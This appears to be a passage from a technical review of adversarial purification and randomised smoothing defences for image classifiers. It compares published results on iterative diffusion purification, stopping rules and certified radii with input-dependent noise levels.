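| ResNet-18, rotation | Clean | 73.64% | 71.97% | 87.57% |
| | Attacked | 0.47% | 38.53% | 39.40% |
| ResNet-18, consistency | Clean | 86.36% | 84.07% | 94.06% |
| | Attacked | 0.15% | 51.42% | 62.29% |
| Wide-ResNet-28, rotation | Clean | 88.68% | 90.94% | 95.55% |
| | Attacked | 8.52% | 51.90% | 52.61% |
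| Wide-ResNet-28, consistency | Clean | 93.40% | 91.89% | 96.93% |
| | Attacked | 3.55% | 53.58% | 63.10% |

On attacked images, choosing a cap for each image came within a point of the oracle with rotation prediction but fell about ten points short with label consistency. All the attacked images had the same budget, so one cap may have suited nearly all of them. Any sensible rule would then have come close to the oracle, so the small gap doesn't show that choosing per image helped. Showing that would require a comparison with the best single cap, which Shi and colleagues' table doesn't include.

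The results for clean images help to interpret oracle accuracy. With ResNet-18 and label consistency, the network got 13.64% of clean images wrong without purification, but the oracle got only 5.94% wrong. These images contained no attack to remove, so more than half of the errors disappeared because the oracle could pick from several altered versions. The same effect probably accounts for part of the oracle's ten-point lead on attacked images. It may also have widened the gap that Tang and colleagues measured with up to 30 filter passes.

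In other tests the loss was a poor guide. On MNIST, with a convolutional network and the Carlini–Wagner attack, at least one cap worked for 98.44% of images, but the cap with the lowest loss worked for only 74.61%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, purification with label consistency lowered the Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy from 74.04% to 61.01%. Recomputing the direction often does not always help. The researchers found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, which tended to get stuck close to the attacked image.

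### Repeating the whole noise-and-denoise round

Lee and Kim tested running DiffPure repeatedly on its own output. On CIFAR-10, with 100 steps of noise per round, robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell steadily as the number of rounds increased. On ImageNet, with 200 steps of noise per round and perturbations of up to 4/255, a second round raised robust accuracy by 5.16 percentage points, from 19.84% to 25.00%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.74 points, from 64.80% to 59.06%.

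The rise in robust accuracy also depends on how effective the attack remains as rounds are added. The strongest attacks computed their gradients through only two rounds of the three-round defence and three rounds of the five-round defence. Lee and Kim reported the lowest accuracy under any of these attacks, but a better attack on the longer defences might reduce the benefit.

Later rounds of purification probably remove much less of an adversarial change than the first. Liu and Wei found that a single round of 20 noise steps left 42% of a small change. If every round left the same fraction, four rounds would leave about 3%, or a quarter of a level from an attack of 8 levels. GDMP uses four rounds of 36 steps each on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim tested a version without its guidance and measured 87.70% clean accuracy but only 38.44% robust accuracy, far lower than expected if so little of the attack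 remained. A weaker effect in later rounds would fit Liu and Wei's finding that denoising barely reduces a change once the remainder lies along the directions in which natural images vary.

GDMP limits the loss of content with guidance, which pulls the image back towards the input at each denoising step. Because the input contains the attack, guidance preserves the attack along with the content. Guidance based on squared pixel differences raised clean accuracy to 89.96% and lowered robust accuracy to 24.06%. With SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, clean accuracy rose to 93.75% and robust accuracy fell to 6.88%.

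Lee and Kim's own defence changes the amount of noise from round to round. In their experiments, using less noise in the first few rounds improved robustness. Their schedule for CIFAR-10 has eight rounds.

| Rounds | Noise steps in each | Noise (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 30 | 14 |
| 5–6 | 50 | 22 |
| 7–8 | 125 | 50 |

The last two rounds use 200 steps each for ImageNet and 80 each for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The defence repeats the whole schedule ten times with fresh noise and combines the results. The next table compares the defence with DiffPure under PGD with EOT.

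| Data and budget | Clean, DiffPure | Clean, gradual | Robust, DiffPure | Robust, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 90.07% | 90.16% | 46.84% | 55.82% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.41% | 90.16% | 79.45% | 83.59% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 71.48% | 70.74% | 38.71% | 42.15% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 97.85% | 95.55% | 34.30% | 49.65% |

The schedule improved robust accuracy in every case and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.3 points. Adversarial training still did better on CIFAR-10, where one network of the same design reached 66.01%.

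Some of the improvement may come from stronger noise rather than repetition, because the last rounds use more noise than DiffPure's single round on all three datasets. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with five denoising steps, raising the noise in a single round from 100 to 200 steps increased robust accuracy from 44.77% to 50.43%. The extra noise lowers clean accuracy, but averaging several runs can recover much of the loss. With 200 steps of noise, averaging 40 runs raised clean accuracy by 8.17 points and left robust accuracy about the same. A single strong round with averaging is therefore competitive with the eight-round schedule on CIFAR-10. SVHN is better evidence for repetition, because it had the largest improvement (15.35 points) even though its last rounds use only slightly more noise than DiffPure (80 steps against 75). A single round with much more noise might still have matched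 that result.

*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) also treats early and late steps differently. It modifies ADP so that the first half of the steps make the classifier's prediction less certain and the second half make it more certain. The early steps move the image away from the class the attack made the classifier favour, and the later steps let the classifier settle on a class again. The switch comes at the halfway point for every image.

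### Combining noise levels within each step

Lee and Kim's schedule applies light and heavy noise in different rounds, whereas *TARO* uses both in every step.

1. Make two noisy copies of the current image, one with light noise and one with heavy noise.
2. Denoise both. Call the results u_f (fine, from light noise) and u_c (coarse, from heavy noise).
3. Combine them into a target image, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).
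4. Move the current image towards the target, and repeat for a fixed number of iterations.

γ sets how much fine detail to put back. If a pixel value is 120 in the coarse version and 130 in the fine one, γ = 0.5 gives a target of 125 and γ = 1 gives 130. With γ = 1.5 the target is 135, which exaggerates the detail that heavy noise removed. The paper reports results for several values of γ on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. The results in the last column also use a term that penalises disagreement between the denoised versions.

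| γ | Clean | Robust, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust, ℓ2, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% | 75.51% |
| 1.0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% | 85.28% |
| 1.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% | 89.05% |
| 2.0 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 72.91% | 86.39% |
| 3.0 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% | 74.86% |

At γ = 1, the coarse version cancels out of the formula, so without the penalty this row gives the result for light noise alone. Raising γ to 1.5 improved clean accuracy by 1.63 points and robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 5.93 points. Under ℓ∞ attacks the gain was 1.11 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.8 points between runs. Most of the ℓ∞ robustness therefore comes from repeated light denoising, and combining noise levels helps mainly against ℓ2 attacks. In the paper's main comparison, adding a third noise level made no clear difference under ℓ∞ attacks, where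 robust accuracy was 88.57% with three levels and 88.27% with two.

These attacks used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purification. When the researchers ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, the two-level version kept 71.09%, so the higher figures probably overstate its robustness. TARO also uses the same γ and number of iterations for every image. The best γ differed between the two norms, so a defender who doesn't know the attack would have to compromise.

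### Rules for stopping

The simplest and usual rule is to run a fixed number of rounds, but someone has to choose that number. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports that the original evaluation of GDMP used four rounds against PGD but two longer rounds, of 50 steps each, against BPDA with EOT. A deployed defence can't change its number of rounds to suit the attack in this way. A fair fixed baseline uses the same number for all attacks, chosen on separate images.

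A loss threshold ends purification when a measure of abnormality, such as the score norm or SOAP's second loss, falls to a level typical of clean images. It adapts to each image without using the label, but this also means it can't detect a change of class. If purification turns a dog into a convincing frog, the loss is low. The loss is also low for an attack that already looks natural, so the rule may stop purification before the first step.

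Another approach is to stop when the classifier's prediction is stable, for example when it stays the same for several passes in a row. The invented example below shows the labels a classifier gives to two attacked photographs of dogs after each pass.

| Pass | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | frog | frog | frog | dog | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |
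| Photograph B | wolf | dog | dog | wolf | dog | wolf | wolf | wolf | wolf |

Suppose purification stops once the same label appears three times in a row. For photograph A, it stops at pass 2 with "frog", one pass too early. The attack pushed this photograph far into the wrong class, so the wrong label was stable from the start. For photograph B, it stops too late, at pass 7 with "wolf". The right label appeared at passes 1, 2 and 4, but never three times in a row, and by pass 5 smoothing had removed the detail that distinguishes a dog from a wolf.

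Changing the number of matching labels required doesn't solve the problem. Requiring two gets B right at pass 2 but stops A even earlier. Requiring four gets A right at pass 6 but stops B at pass 8, still with the label "wolf". A fixed count of four passes would classify both correctly. Ignoring the first few passes could avoid stopping early on cases like A, but it would smooth clean images unnecessarily.

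For purifiers that use random noise, the defender can instead run several copies and stop when enough of them agree. This avoids relying on one lucky run, but it can be a much stricter condition than a majority vote. Suppose each of ten independent runs has a 70% chance of giving the right label. The right label then wins more than half of the votes 85% of the time, but at least nine runs agree on it only 15% of the time. A rule that requires nine to agree would usually continue purifying an image that a majority vote would already get right, and might destroy its content. If each run is right 95% of the time, at least nine agree on the right label 91% of the time. Agreement can also fail in the same way as a stable prediction, because all ten runs may agree on the attacker's label before the image has been purified enough.

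### A stopping rule tested against fixed counts

*Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping at a loss threshold with running a fixed number of steps, though for image generation rather than classification. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text, and a technique called DreamBooth trains it further on a few photographs of a person so that it can generate new pictures of them. Small changes to the photographs can spoil this training, and some people add such changes to their own photographs to prevent imitation. A purifier can therefore also be used to defeat this protection.

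Their method, UDAP, relies on the fact that Stable Diffusion reconstructs clean images better than attacked ones. It has three steps.

1. Convert the photograph into the compressed form that Stable Diffusion works with.
2. Run the deterministic DDIM sampler from this form towards noise and back again, and measure the squared difference between the reconstruction and the input photograph.
3. If the difference is above a threshold, adjust the compressed form to reduce it and return to step 2, up to a maximum of 100 repetitions. Otherwise, convert the result back into a photograph.

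In the researchers' examples, the average difference was 0.004 for clean images and 0.034, 0.056 and 0.669 for three kinds of attack. They set the threshold at 0.004, the average for 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs.

To test the rule, they used two clean and two attacked photographs of each of 50 people. They purified the photographs, trained Stable Diffusion on them and examined the faces it generated. Identity match measures how closely these faces resemble the real person, and higher is better. FID measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, and lower is better.

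| Stopping rule | Identity match | FID | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.002 | 0.66 | 146.72 | 18 |
| Threshold 0.003 | 0.66 | 144.81 | 7 |
| Threshold 0.004 | 0.63 | 145.66 | 3 |
| Threshold 0.005 | 0.28 | 232.91 | 2 |
| 100 repetitions | 0.68 | 144.27 | 15 |
| 50 repetitions | 0.22 | 164.53 | 8 |

No threshold beat 100 repetitions on either measure of quality, so the benefit of the rule is speed. A threshold of 0.003 gave nearly the same quality in less than half the time. The rule is sensitive to the choice of threshold. Raising it from 0.004 to 0.005 made the process stop too early and ruined the identity match, while lowering it to 0.002 made the process slower than running all 100 repetitions. Many photographs probably never reached that threshold, so the checks added time without ending the process.

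The result at 0.004 suggests that the rule did more than save time by leaving alone the clean photographs, which made up half of the set. Even if the clean photographs took no time, the attacked ones would have averaged only 6 seconds, less than the 8 seconds for 50 repetitions, yet the identity match was 0.63 instead of 0.22. This would make sense if some attacked photographs needed many more repetitions than others.

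The 50-repetition result is odd, however, because it appears to be worse than no purification at all. In a separate test by Zheng and colleagues, photographs that were all attacked and not purified gave an identity match of 0.40, whereas the 50 repetitions were run on a half-clean set. The low score may be a fluke or specific to that setting. The researchers tried only two fixed counts, and a count of 70 or 80 might have matched the threshold's quality with a moderate amount of computation. Their attacks also did not target UDAP's loss. An attacker who knew the rule could try to keep the reconstruction difference below the threshold, so that UDAP would stop at the first check.

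## Varying the noise while keeping a provable guarantee

Attacks give only an upper limit on a purifier's robust accuracy, whereas randomised smoothing has a provable guarantee. But the proof relies on the defence using the same noise size σ for every input. A defence that sets σ separately for each input needs a different proof, and the known proofs all restrict how it can set σ.

### The certified radius

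The certified radius R is the distance from an input within which the label provably does not change. Suppose a base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph as "dog". We can then derive R in five steps.

1. The noisy copies form a Gaussian cloud of width σ centred on the photograph, and a share p of the cloud lies in the region that the classifier labels "dog".
2. An attacker who changes the photograph by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d without changing its width.
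3. The proof uses no fact about the classifier except p, so it has to allow for the worst classifier with that p. This is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, establishes that no other shape loses votes faster.
4. For a share p of the cloud to lie on the "dog" side, the centre must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal distribution function.
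5. "Dog" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, so

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This matches the flat-boundary formula of Ford and colleagues, which was an approximation for real networks, but here it is a guaranteed minimum.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R = 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. With σ = 1.0 and p = 0.80, R = 1.0 × 0.84 = 0.84. If both results are for the same photograph, the heavier noise gives the better guarantee even though it causes 20 times as many wrong votes. But another photograph with p = 0.99 at σ = 0.25 might have p = 0.45 at σ = 1.0, because its identifying detail is finer. It would have a radius of 0.58 with light noise and no certificate with heavy noise.

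Light noise also limits the radius, because the defence estimates p from a sample of votes and uses a cautious lower bound. Even if 10,000 votes all agree, the bound on p at the usual error rate of 0.1% is 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can then have a radius above 0.80.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) looked for the σ that gives each CIFAR-10 test image its largest certified radius, and found that this σ varied substantially between images. Chance affects this comparison less than a comparison of single purified images, because each radius is calculated from thousands of votes. When every image had the same σ, raising it from 0.25 to 1.0 increased the share of images certified to a radius of 1.0 from 0% to 19.3%, but reduced the share classified correctly from 86.6% to 48.0%.

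A certificate covers every attack within the radius, including attacks by someone who knows the whole defence. If an attacker changed the image by less than R before the defence received it, the original would have got the same label. The label may still be wrong, since a classifier that labels every image "dog" has p = 1 everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius r, which is the share of test images that the defence labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The 0.1% error rate applies to each image, so a million certificates could include about 1,000 false ones.

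The radius is an ℓ2 distance, so it does not cover a slight rotation of the picture, which can change many pixels by a large amount. A small radius also does not rule out the standard ℓ∞ attack, because on CIFAR-10 the radius must reach 1.74 to cover the whole budget of 8/255.

### Why a free choice of σ breaks the proof

Suppose a selector picks σ = 0.25 for a photograph, and the vote gives p = 0.99 and R = 0.58. An attacker then changes the photograph by 0.1, and the selector picks σ = 1.0 for the changed version. The defence now votes over a much wider cloud, so step 2 of the proof no longer holds, and the 99% share at σ = 0.25 puts no useful limit on the votes at σ = 1.0. "Frog" may win, which would make the certificate false for a change less than a fifth of its stated radius.

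An early version of the method in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2020) had this flaw. It adjusted σ for each input by gradient ascent to maximise the estimated radius, then calculated the certificate as if σ were the same everywhere. In a later version, Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that another input inside the certified region might get a different label, and they add a repair. They also report that they never found two inputs with different labels and overlapping certified regions. This is weak reassurance, because the images in a test set usually lie far apart, whereas an attacker would search close to a particular image for an input with a different label.

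### How slowly σ would have to vary

One possible repair is to let σ change so gradually that nearby images get almost the same noise. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how gradual the change must be. Let σ₀ be the noise at the original image, σ₁ a smaller noise size at the changed image, and N the number of values in an image. They proved that if

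$$\ln\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} + 1 - \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_0^2} \;<\; \frac{2\ln(1-p)}{N}$$

then the vote at the original cannot certify the changed image, however close the two are. A similar condition applies when σ₁ is larger than σ₀. The table gives the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem leaves open.

| Data set | Values per image | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
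| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10 with p = 0.999, a 5% drop in σ anywhere within the radius invalidates the certificate. On ImageNet, a drop of less than 1% is enough. These figures apply when the changed image is almost identical to the original. When the images differ more, the two noise sizes have to be even closer.

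The limit is tighter in high dimensions because the amount of noise is easy to detect. In N dimensions, the length of a Gaussian noise vector is close to σ√N, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ. For CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 1.0, nearly all noise vectors have lengths between 53 and 58. Suppose a classifier answers "dog" if the noise is longer than 53.2 and "frog" if it is shorter. At σ₀ = 1.0, "dog" gets 99.9% of the votes. At σ₁ = 0.95, the typical length falls to 52.7, and "frog" gets about 80%, although the image is the same. No real network works like this, but the proof uses only p, so it can't rule out such a classifier. In two dimensions, the lengths at σ = 1.0 and σ = 0.95 overlap almost completely, and no classifier could exploit the difference.

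To obtain valid certificates, Súkeník and colleagues required the natural logarithm of the noise level σ to change by at most r per unit of ℓ2 distance. The certified radius is the largest distance within which the label is guaranteed to stay the same, whether σ rises or falls at the maximum permitted rate. They add more noise to images far from their 20 nearest neighbours in the training data, because they assume that these isolated images are also far from a decision boundary.

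The experiments used r = 0.01 and 0.02, which leaves the selector little freedom to vary σ. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 would require two images to be an ℓ2 distance of 139 apart at r = 0.01, or 69 at r = 0.02, but the largest possible distance between two CIFAR-10 images is 55. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the average σ was about 5% above its base value.

The gain was correspondingly small. Certified accuracy improved at base noise sizes of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly because the cutoff at the maximum radius became less abrupt, but it was generally worse at 0.50. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.2% to 78.0% at a base of 0.25 and hardly changed at the other two, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Numerical problems prevented the method from running on ImageNet. On artificial data designed to suit the selector, choosing σ for each input raised accuracy by 1.7 points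 in two dimensions, with r = 0.2. The gain disappeared in 400 dimensions, where the researchers lowered r to 0.005.

The theorem restricts only pairs of images that get different noise, so it still allows noise that is constant within each certified region and changes abruptly between regions. This approach requires a proof that the noise does not change within the certified radius around an image.

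### Remembering earlier inputs

A defence can rule out jumps by keeping a record. Súkeník and colleagues describe a method by Wang and colleagues (2021) that divides the space of images into regions during use and gives each region one noise level σ. Every certified ball must fit inside one region. Alfarra and colleagues store each input with its label and certified region, and prevent any new region from overlapping an old one with a different label.

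The guarantee then depends on the order in which inputs arrive. Suppose images A and B have different labels and lie 0.80 apart, with radii of 0.58 and 0.50 before any correction. If A arrives first and keeps its radius, the defence has to cut B's to 0.22, whereas if B arrives first, it has to cut A's to 0.30. An attacker who can submit inputs could therefore try to shrink a target's radius by submitting nearby inputs before the target arrives.

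The record is also awkward to maintain. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera at a secure building, which would have to keep the same record for its whole working life because a restart would erase the regions that made earlier certificates valid. Processing images in parallel is also difficult, since every computer would need an up-to-date copy of the record. A fixed smoothing defence avoids these problems because its answer depends only on the current image.

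### A cascade that starts with the heaviest noise

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, try several noise levels in order, so they don't need a separate selector. A diffusion model removes the noise from each noisy copy of the input before an ordinary classifier labels it.

1. Take a vote at the largest σ.
2. If one class has more than half of the votes, with enough margin for sampling error, return it.
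3. Otherwise, repeat the vote at the next smaller σ.
4. If no level produces a majority, abstain.

The certificate has to cover every level the cascade has tried. An attacker can change the answer by overturning the final vote, but also by giving a wrong class a majority at an earlier level, so that the cascade stops there. The certified radius is therefore the shortest distance at which either could happen. For a cascade that stops at level k with the label ŷ,

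$$R=\min\left\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(p),\ \min_{k'>k,\;y\ne\hat y}\sigma_{k'}\Phi^{-1}(1-p_{k',y})\right\}$$

where p is the share of votes for ŷ at level k, and p with two subscripts is the share for a wrong class y at an earlier level k′. The defence uses a lower bound for p and upper bounds for the others.

Suppose "cat" gets 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0, where no class has a majority, and "dog" gets 95% at σ = 0.5. The final vote alone would give a certified radius of 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. But an input change of size 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.60) = 0.25 might raise "cat" to half of the votes at σ = 1.0, so the certified radius is only 0.25. If "cat" had 20% at σ = 1.0 and no other wrong class had more, the radius would stay at 0.82.

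Jeong and Shin compared the cascade with fixed levels on CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy at four radii. The last row adds fine-tuning of the diffusion model to encourage varied outputs when the classifier would otherwise be confidently wrong.

| Defence | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 89.5% | 59.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 50.6% | 31.0% | 14.3% |
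| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | 11.8% |
| Cascade of all three | 80.5% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 11.8% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 16.2% |

The cascade without fine-tuning was 31.9 points more accurate than fixed σ = 1.0 at radius 0, and almost as accurate at large radii. But it was 13.2 points less accurate than fixed σ = 0.5 at radius 0.5, and 9.3 points less accurate at radius 1.0. Part of this loss comes from stopping at the largest σ that produces a majority, even when a smaller σ would give a larger radius. For example, an image with p = 0.55 at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of at most 0.13, even if a vote at σ = 0.25 would have given it 0.58.

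The cascade also can't recover from a confident mistake at an early level. With fixed σ = 1.0, 43.8% of the test images were errors without a clear majority and 7.6% were errors with one. The cascade reduced errors without a clear majority to 5.0% but increased errors with one to 14.5%.

The average certified radius combines all radii in one figure, counting wrongly classified images as 0. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.646 for fixed σ = 0.5 and 0.579 for the cascade without fine-tuning. On ImageNet the cascade scored higher, with 0.752 against 0.703 for fixed σ = 0.5. So whether the cascade is better overall depends on the dataset as well as on the attack sizes that matter.

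### Certifying the choice of σ

Dual randomised smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, smooths the selector as well as the classifier. Choosing among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 is a three-class classification problem, so the selector can take a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. The formula used for the classifier then also gives a radius within which the selector's choice provably does not change.

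Their theorem concerns an image x₀ for which the selector picks σ₀. Suppose the selector makes the same choice everywhere within a distance R_σ, and the classifier with noise fixed at σ₀ gives the same label everywhere within R_c. Then the complete defence gives the same label everywhere within

$$R=\min(R_\sigma,\,R_c)$$

The guarantee holds for any image x closer to x₀ than both R_σ and R_c. Because x is within R_σ, the selector picks σ₀ for it, so the defence treats x exactly as a fixed defence with σ₀ would. Because x is also within R_c, the ordinary certificate guarantees that this fixed defence gives x the same label as x₀. The proof doesn't depend on what the selector does outside the smaller radius.

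This doesn't contradict the limit that Súkeník and colleagues proved, because σ is constant within each certified ball, so no certificate connects two images with different noise. The flexibility comes from keeping σ constant in this way, since the argument works with any valid certificate for fixed σ. Sun and colleagues instead say that they get round the limit by using a proof based on how fast the vote can change with distance, rather than the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

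Both votes rely on samples, so each certificate could be false. The researchers allow each a failure probability of 0.05%, so the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum, 0.1%, even if the failures are related. With 100,000 votes, σ = 1.0 and a 99% share for the winning class, allowing 0.05% instead of 0.1% reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

The following certificate uses invented vote counts for a photograph of a dog.

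1. The selector takes 10,000 votes at σ = 1.0, and 7,600 of them favour σ = 0.25. With a failure probability of 0.05%, the true share is at least 74.6%, so R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.746) = 0.66.
2. The classifier takes 10,000 votes at σ = 0.25, and 9,930 of them are for "dog". The true share is at least 99.0%, so R_c = 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.990) = 0.58.
3. The defence returns "dog" with a certified radius of 0.58 and a total failure probability of at most 0.1%.

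If only 6,100 votes in the first step had favoured σ = 0.25, both R_σ and the final radius would have been 0.24, even though the vote for "dog" was almost unanimous. A useful selector therefore has to be stable as well as accurate.

To train the selector, the researchers estimated the certified radius of each training image at every candidate σ, using 100 votes per level, and taught the selector to prefer levels with larger radii. The training penalised a choice more when it would lose a lot of radius, and rewarded choices that stayed the same under noise. The researchers then fine-tuned the classifier on images with noise at the levels the selector had picked.

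### What dual smoothing gained

The headline gains on CIFAR-10 are relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over Jeong and Shin's cascade, at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy rose from 39.15% to 45.27%, a gain of 6.12 percentage points, and at radius 0.75 it rose by 5.69 points. The table also includes the fixed noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested.

| CIFAR-10 | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
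|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 35.30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.49% | 49.46% | 38.20% | 19.54% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 47.98% | 32.17% | 25.16% | 14.49% | 7.32% | 4.89% |
| Cascade | 76.51% | 39.15% | 28.46% | 15.95% | 7.91% | 5.31% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.53% | 45.27% | 34.15% | 17.84% | 8.83% | 6.65% |

Dual smoothing scored 5.98 points below the cascade at radius 0. It also scored below fixed σ = 0.5 at every radius in the table up to 1.25, and beat all the fixed levels only at 1.75 and above. The comparison with fixed levels favours dual smoothing, because only its classifier had been fine-tuned. When both used the same classifier without fine-tuning, at every radius in the table at least one fixed level did better than dual smoothing.

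Results on ImageNet follow a similar pattern. The researchers offered the selector only two levels, 0.5 and 1.0.

| ImageNet | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

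Dual smoothing's reported relative gains over the cascade are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. It did worse than the cascade by 1.0 point at radius 0 and by 8.2 points at radius 2.0. At every radius in the table, one of the two fixed noise levels beat dual smoothing.

An operator who knows which attack size matters would therefore usually do better with a fixed σ suited to that size. Dual smoothing is more useful when one system has to give good guarantees at both small and large radii. On ImageNet, for example, it certified 17.0% of images to a radius of 2.0, where fixed σ = 0.5 certified none, but its rate at radius 1.0 was 4.4 percentage points lower.

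When the researchers added σ = 0.75 to the three noise levels on CIFAR-10, without fine-tuning the classifier, certified accuracy fell at every radius they reported. At radius 0.5, it fell from 41.28% to 35.03%. They suggest that a fourth option makes it harder to select the best level and to keep that selection stable under noise. Using only 0.25 and 0.5 raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 48.42%, but no image then had a certified radius of 1.75 or more.

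Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 14.07 seconds with a fixed σ and 22.58 seconds with dual smoothing, which is 60% longer. The cascade averaged 20.21 seconds, but an image that reached the third level took about 42 seconds. These times are for 10,000 votes on one graphics card. A defence could save time by taking fewer votes on easy inputs.

A radius of 1.75 is just large enough to cover the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Dual smoothing certified 8.83% of CIFAR-10 images at that radius, while adversarially trained networks keep far higher accuracy against the strongest known attacks at the same budget. The two figures measure different things, since a certificate gives only a lower limit on robustness.

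### Certifying a defence that works in steps

The methods above certify a choice of noise level. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) certifies a sequence of steps in which each step can depend on earlier results. The proof uses differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a noisy output can reveal about its input data. Here the data are an image, and an attack can change the label only if the noisy outputs reveal enough to distinguish the attacked image from the original.

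Suppose step i looks at the input through Gaussian noise of size σ_i. For two images a distance d apart, the ratio d/σ_i measures how easily that step's output distinguishes them. Over several steps, the squares of these ratios add up. The sequence therefore has the same certificate as a single look with noise σ, where

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

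and p is the share of complete runs that end with the winning label. Two steps with noise of 0.71 each are equivalent to one step with 0.5. Eight equal steps would need noise of 1.41 each. The formula is the same whether or not later steps depend on earlier results, so adapting to the input does not reduce the radius. But each extra look at the original image uses up part of a fixed noise budget.

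Lyu and colleagues used this theorem to build a two-step defence against ℓ∞ attacks.

1. Add noise to the image, and let a network predict a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel, so that irrelevant areas get weights near 0.
2. Multiply the original image by the mask and add fresh noise, with less noise the more the mask removes.
3. Combine the two noisy images into one and classify it.
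4. Repeat the whole process many times and take the majority vote.

An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, so hiding pixels removes part of the attack. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the maximum ℓ2 norm of the remaining change halves, and the second step can use half as much noise for the same guarantee. This doesn't work against an ℓ2 attacker, who could concentrate the whole change in the pixels the mask keeps.

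The benefit depends on how much of the picture is irrelevant. The researchers placed CIFAR-10 images at random positions along the edges of larger background photographs. On pictures 96 pixels wide with σ = 1.0, the defence classified 56.3% correctly, against 33.8% for ordinary smoothing and 41.3% for the best alternative. On the original 32-pixel images, the figures were 49.3% and 48.0%, a small difference for a test of 200 images. The accuracy of Súkeník and colleagues' method, run with its published code, fell from 44.6% to 10.4% as the pictures grew.

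On photographs of faces, where the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004 rose from 45.0% to 79.3%. The gain on ordinary ImageNet photographs was much smaller, from 48.9% to 50.5% at a radius of 0.001. That radius is a quarter of one level on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Stored images normally use whole levels, so the guarantee does not cover even the smallest possible change to one. With more noise, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.005, or 1.3 levels, rose from 21.7% to 23.1%.

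Further processing of a noisy output does not weaken the guarantee, which is the most useful part of the theory for iterative purification. The noise budget applies only to steps that use the original input. DiffPure's usual 100 steps of noise are equivalent to adding noise of σ = 0.17 to an image at full contrast, so a majority vote over many complete runs is a form of randomised smoothing with σ = 0.17. Later rounds, or a stopping rule that uses only the purified images, can change p but not σ. With 10,000 votes, the largest radius this can guarantee is 0.54, slightly above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

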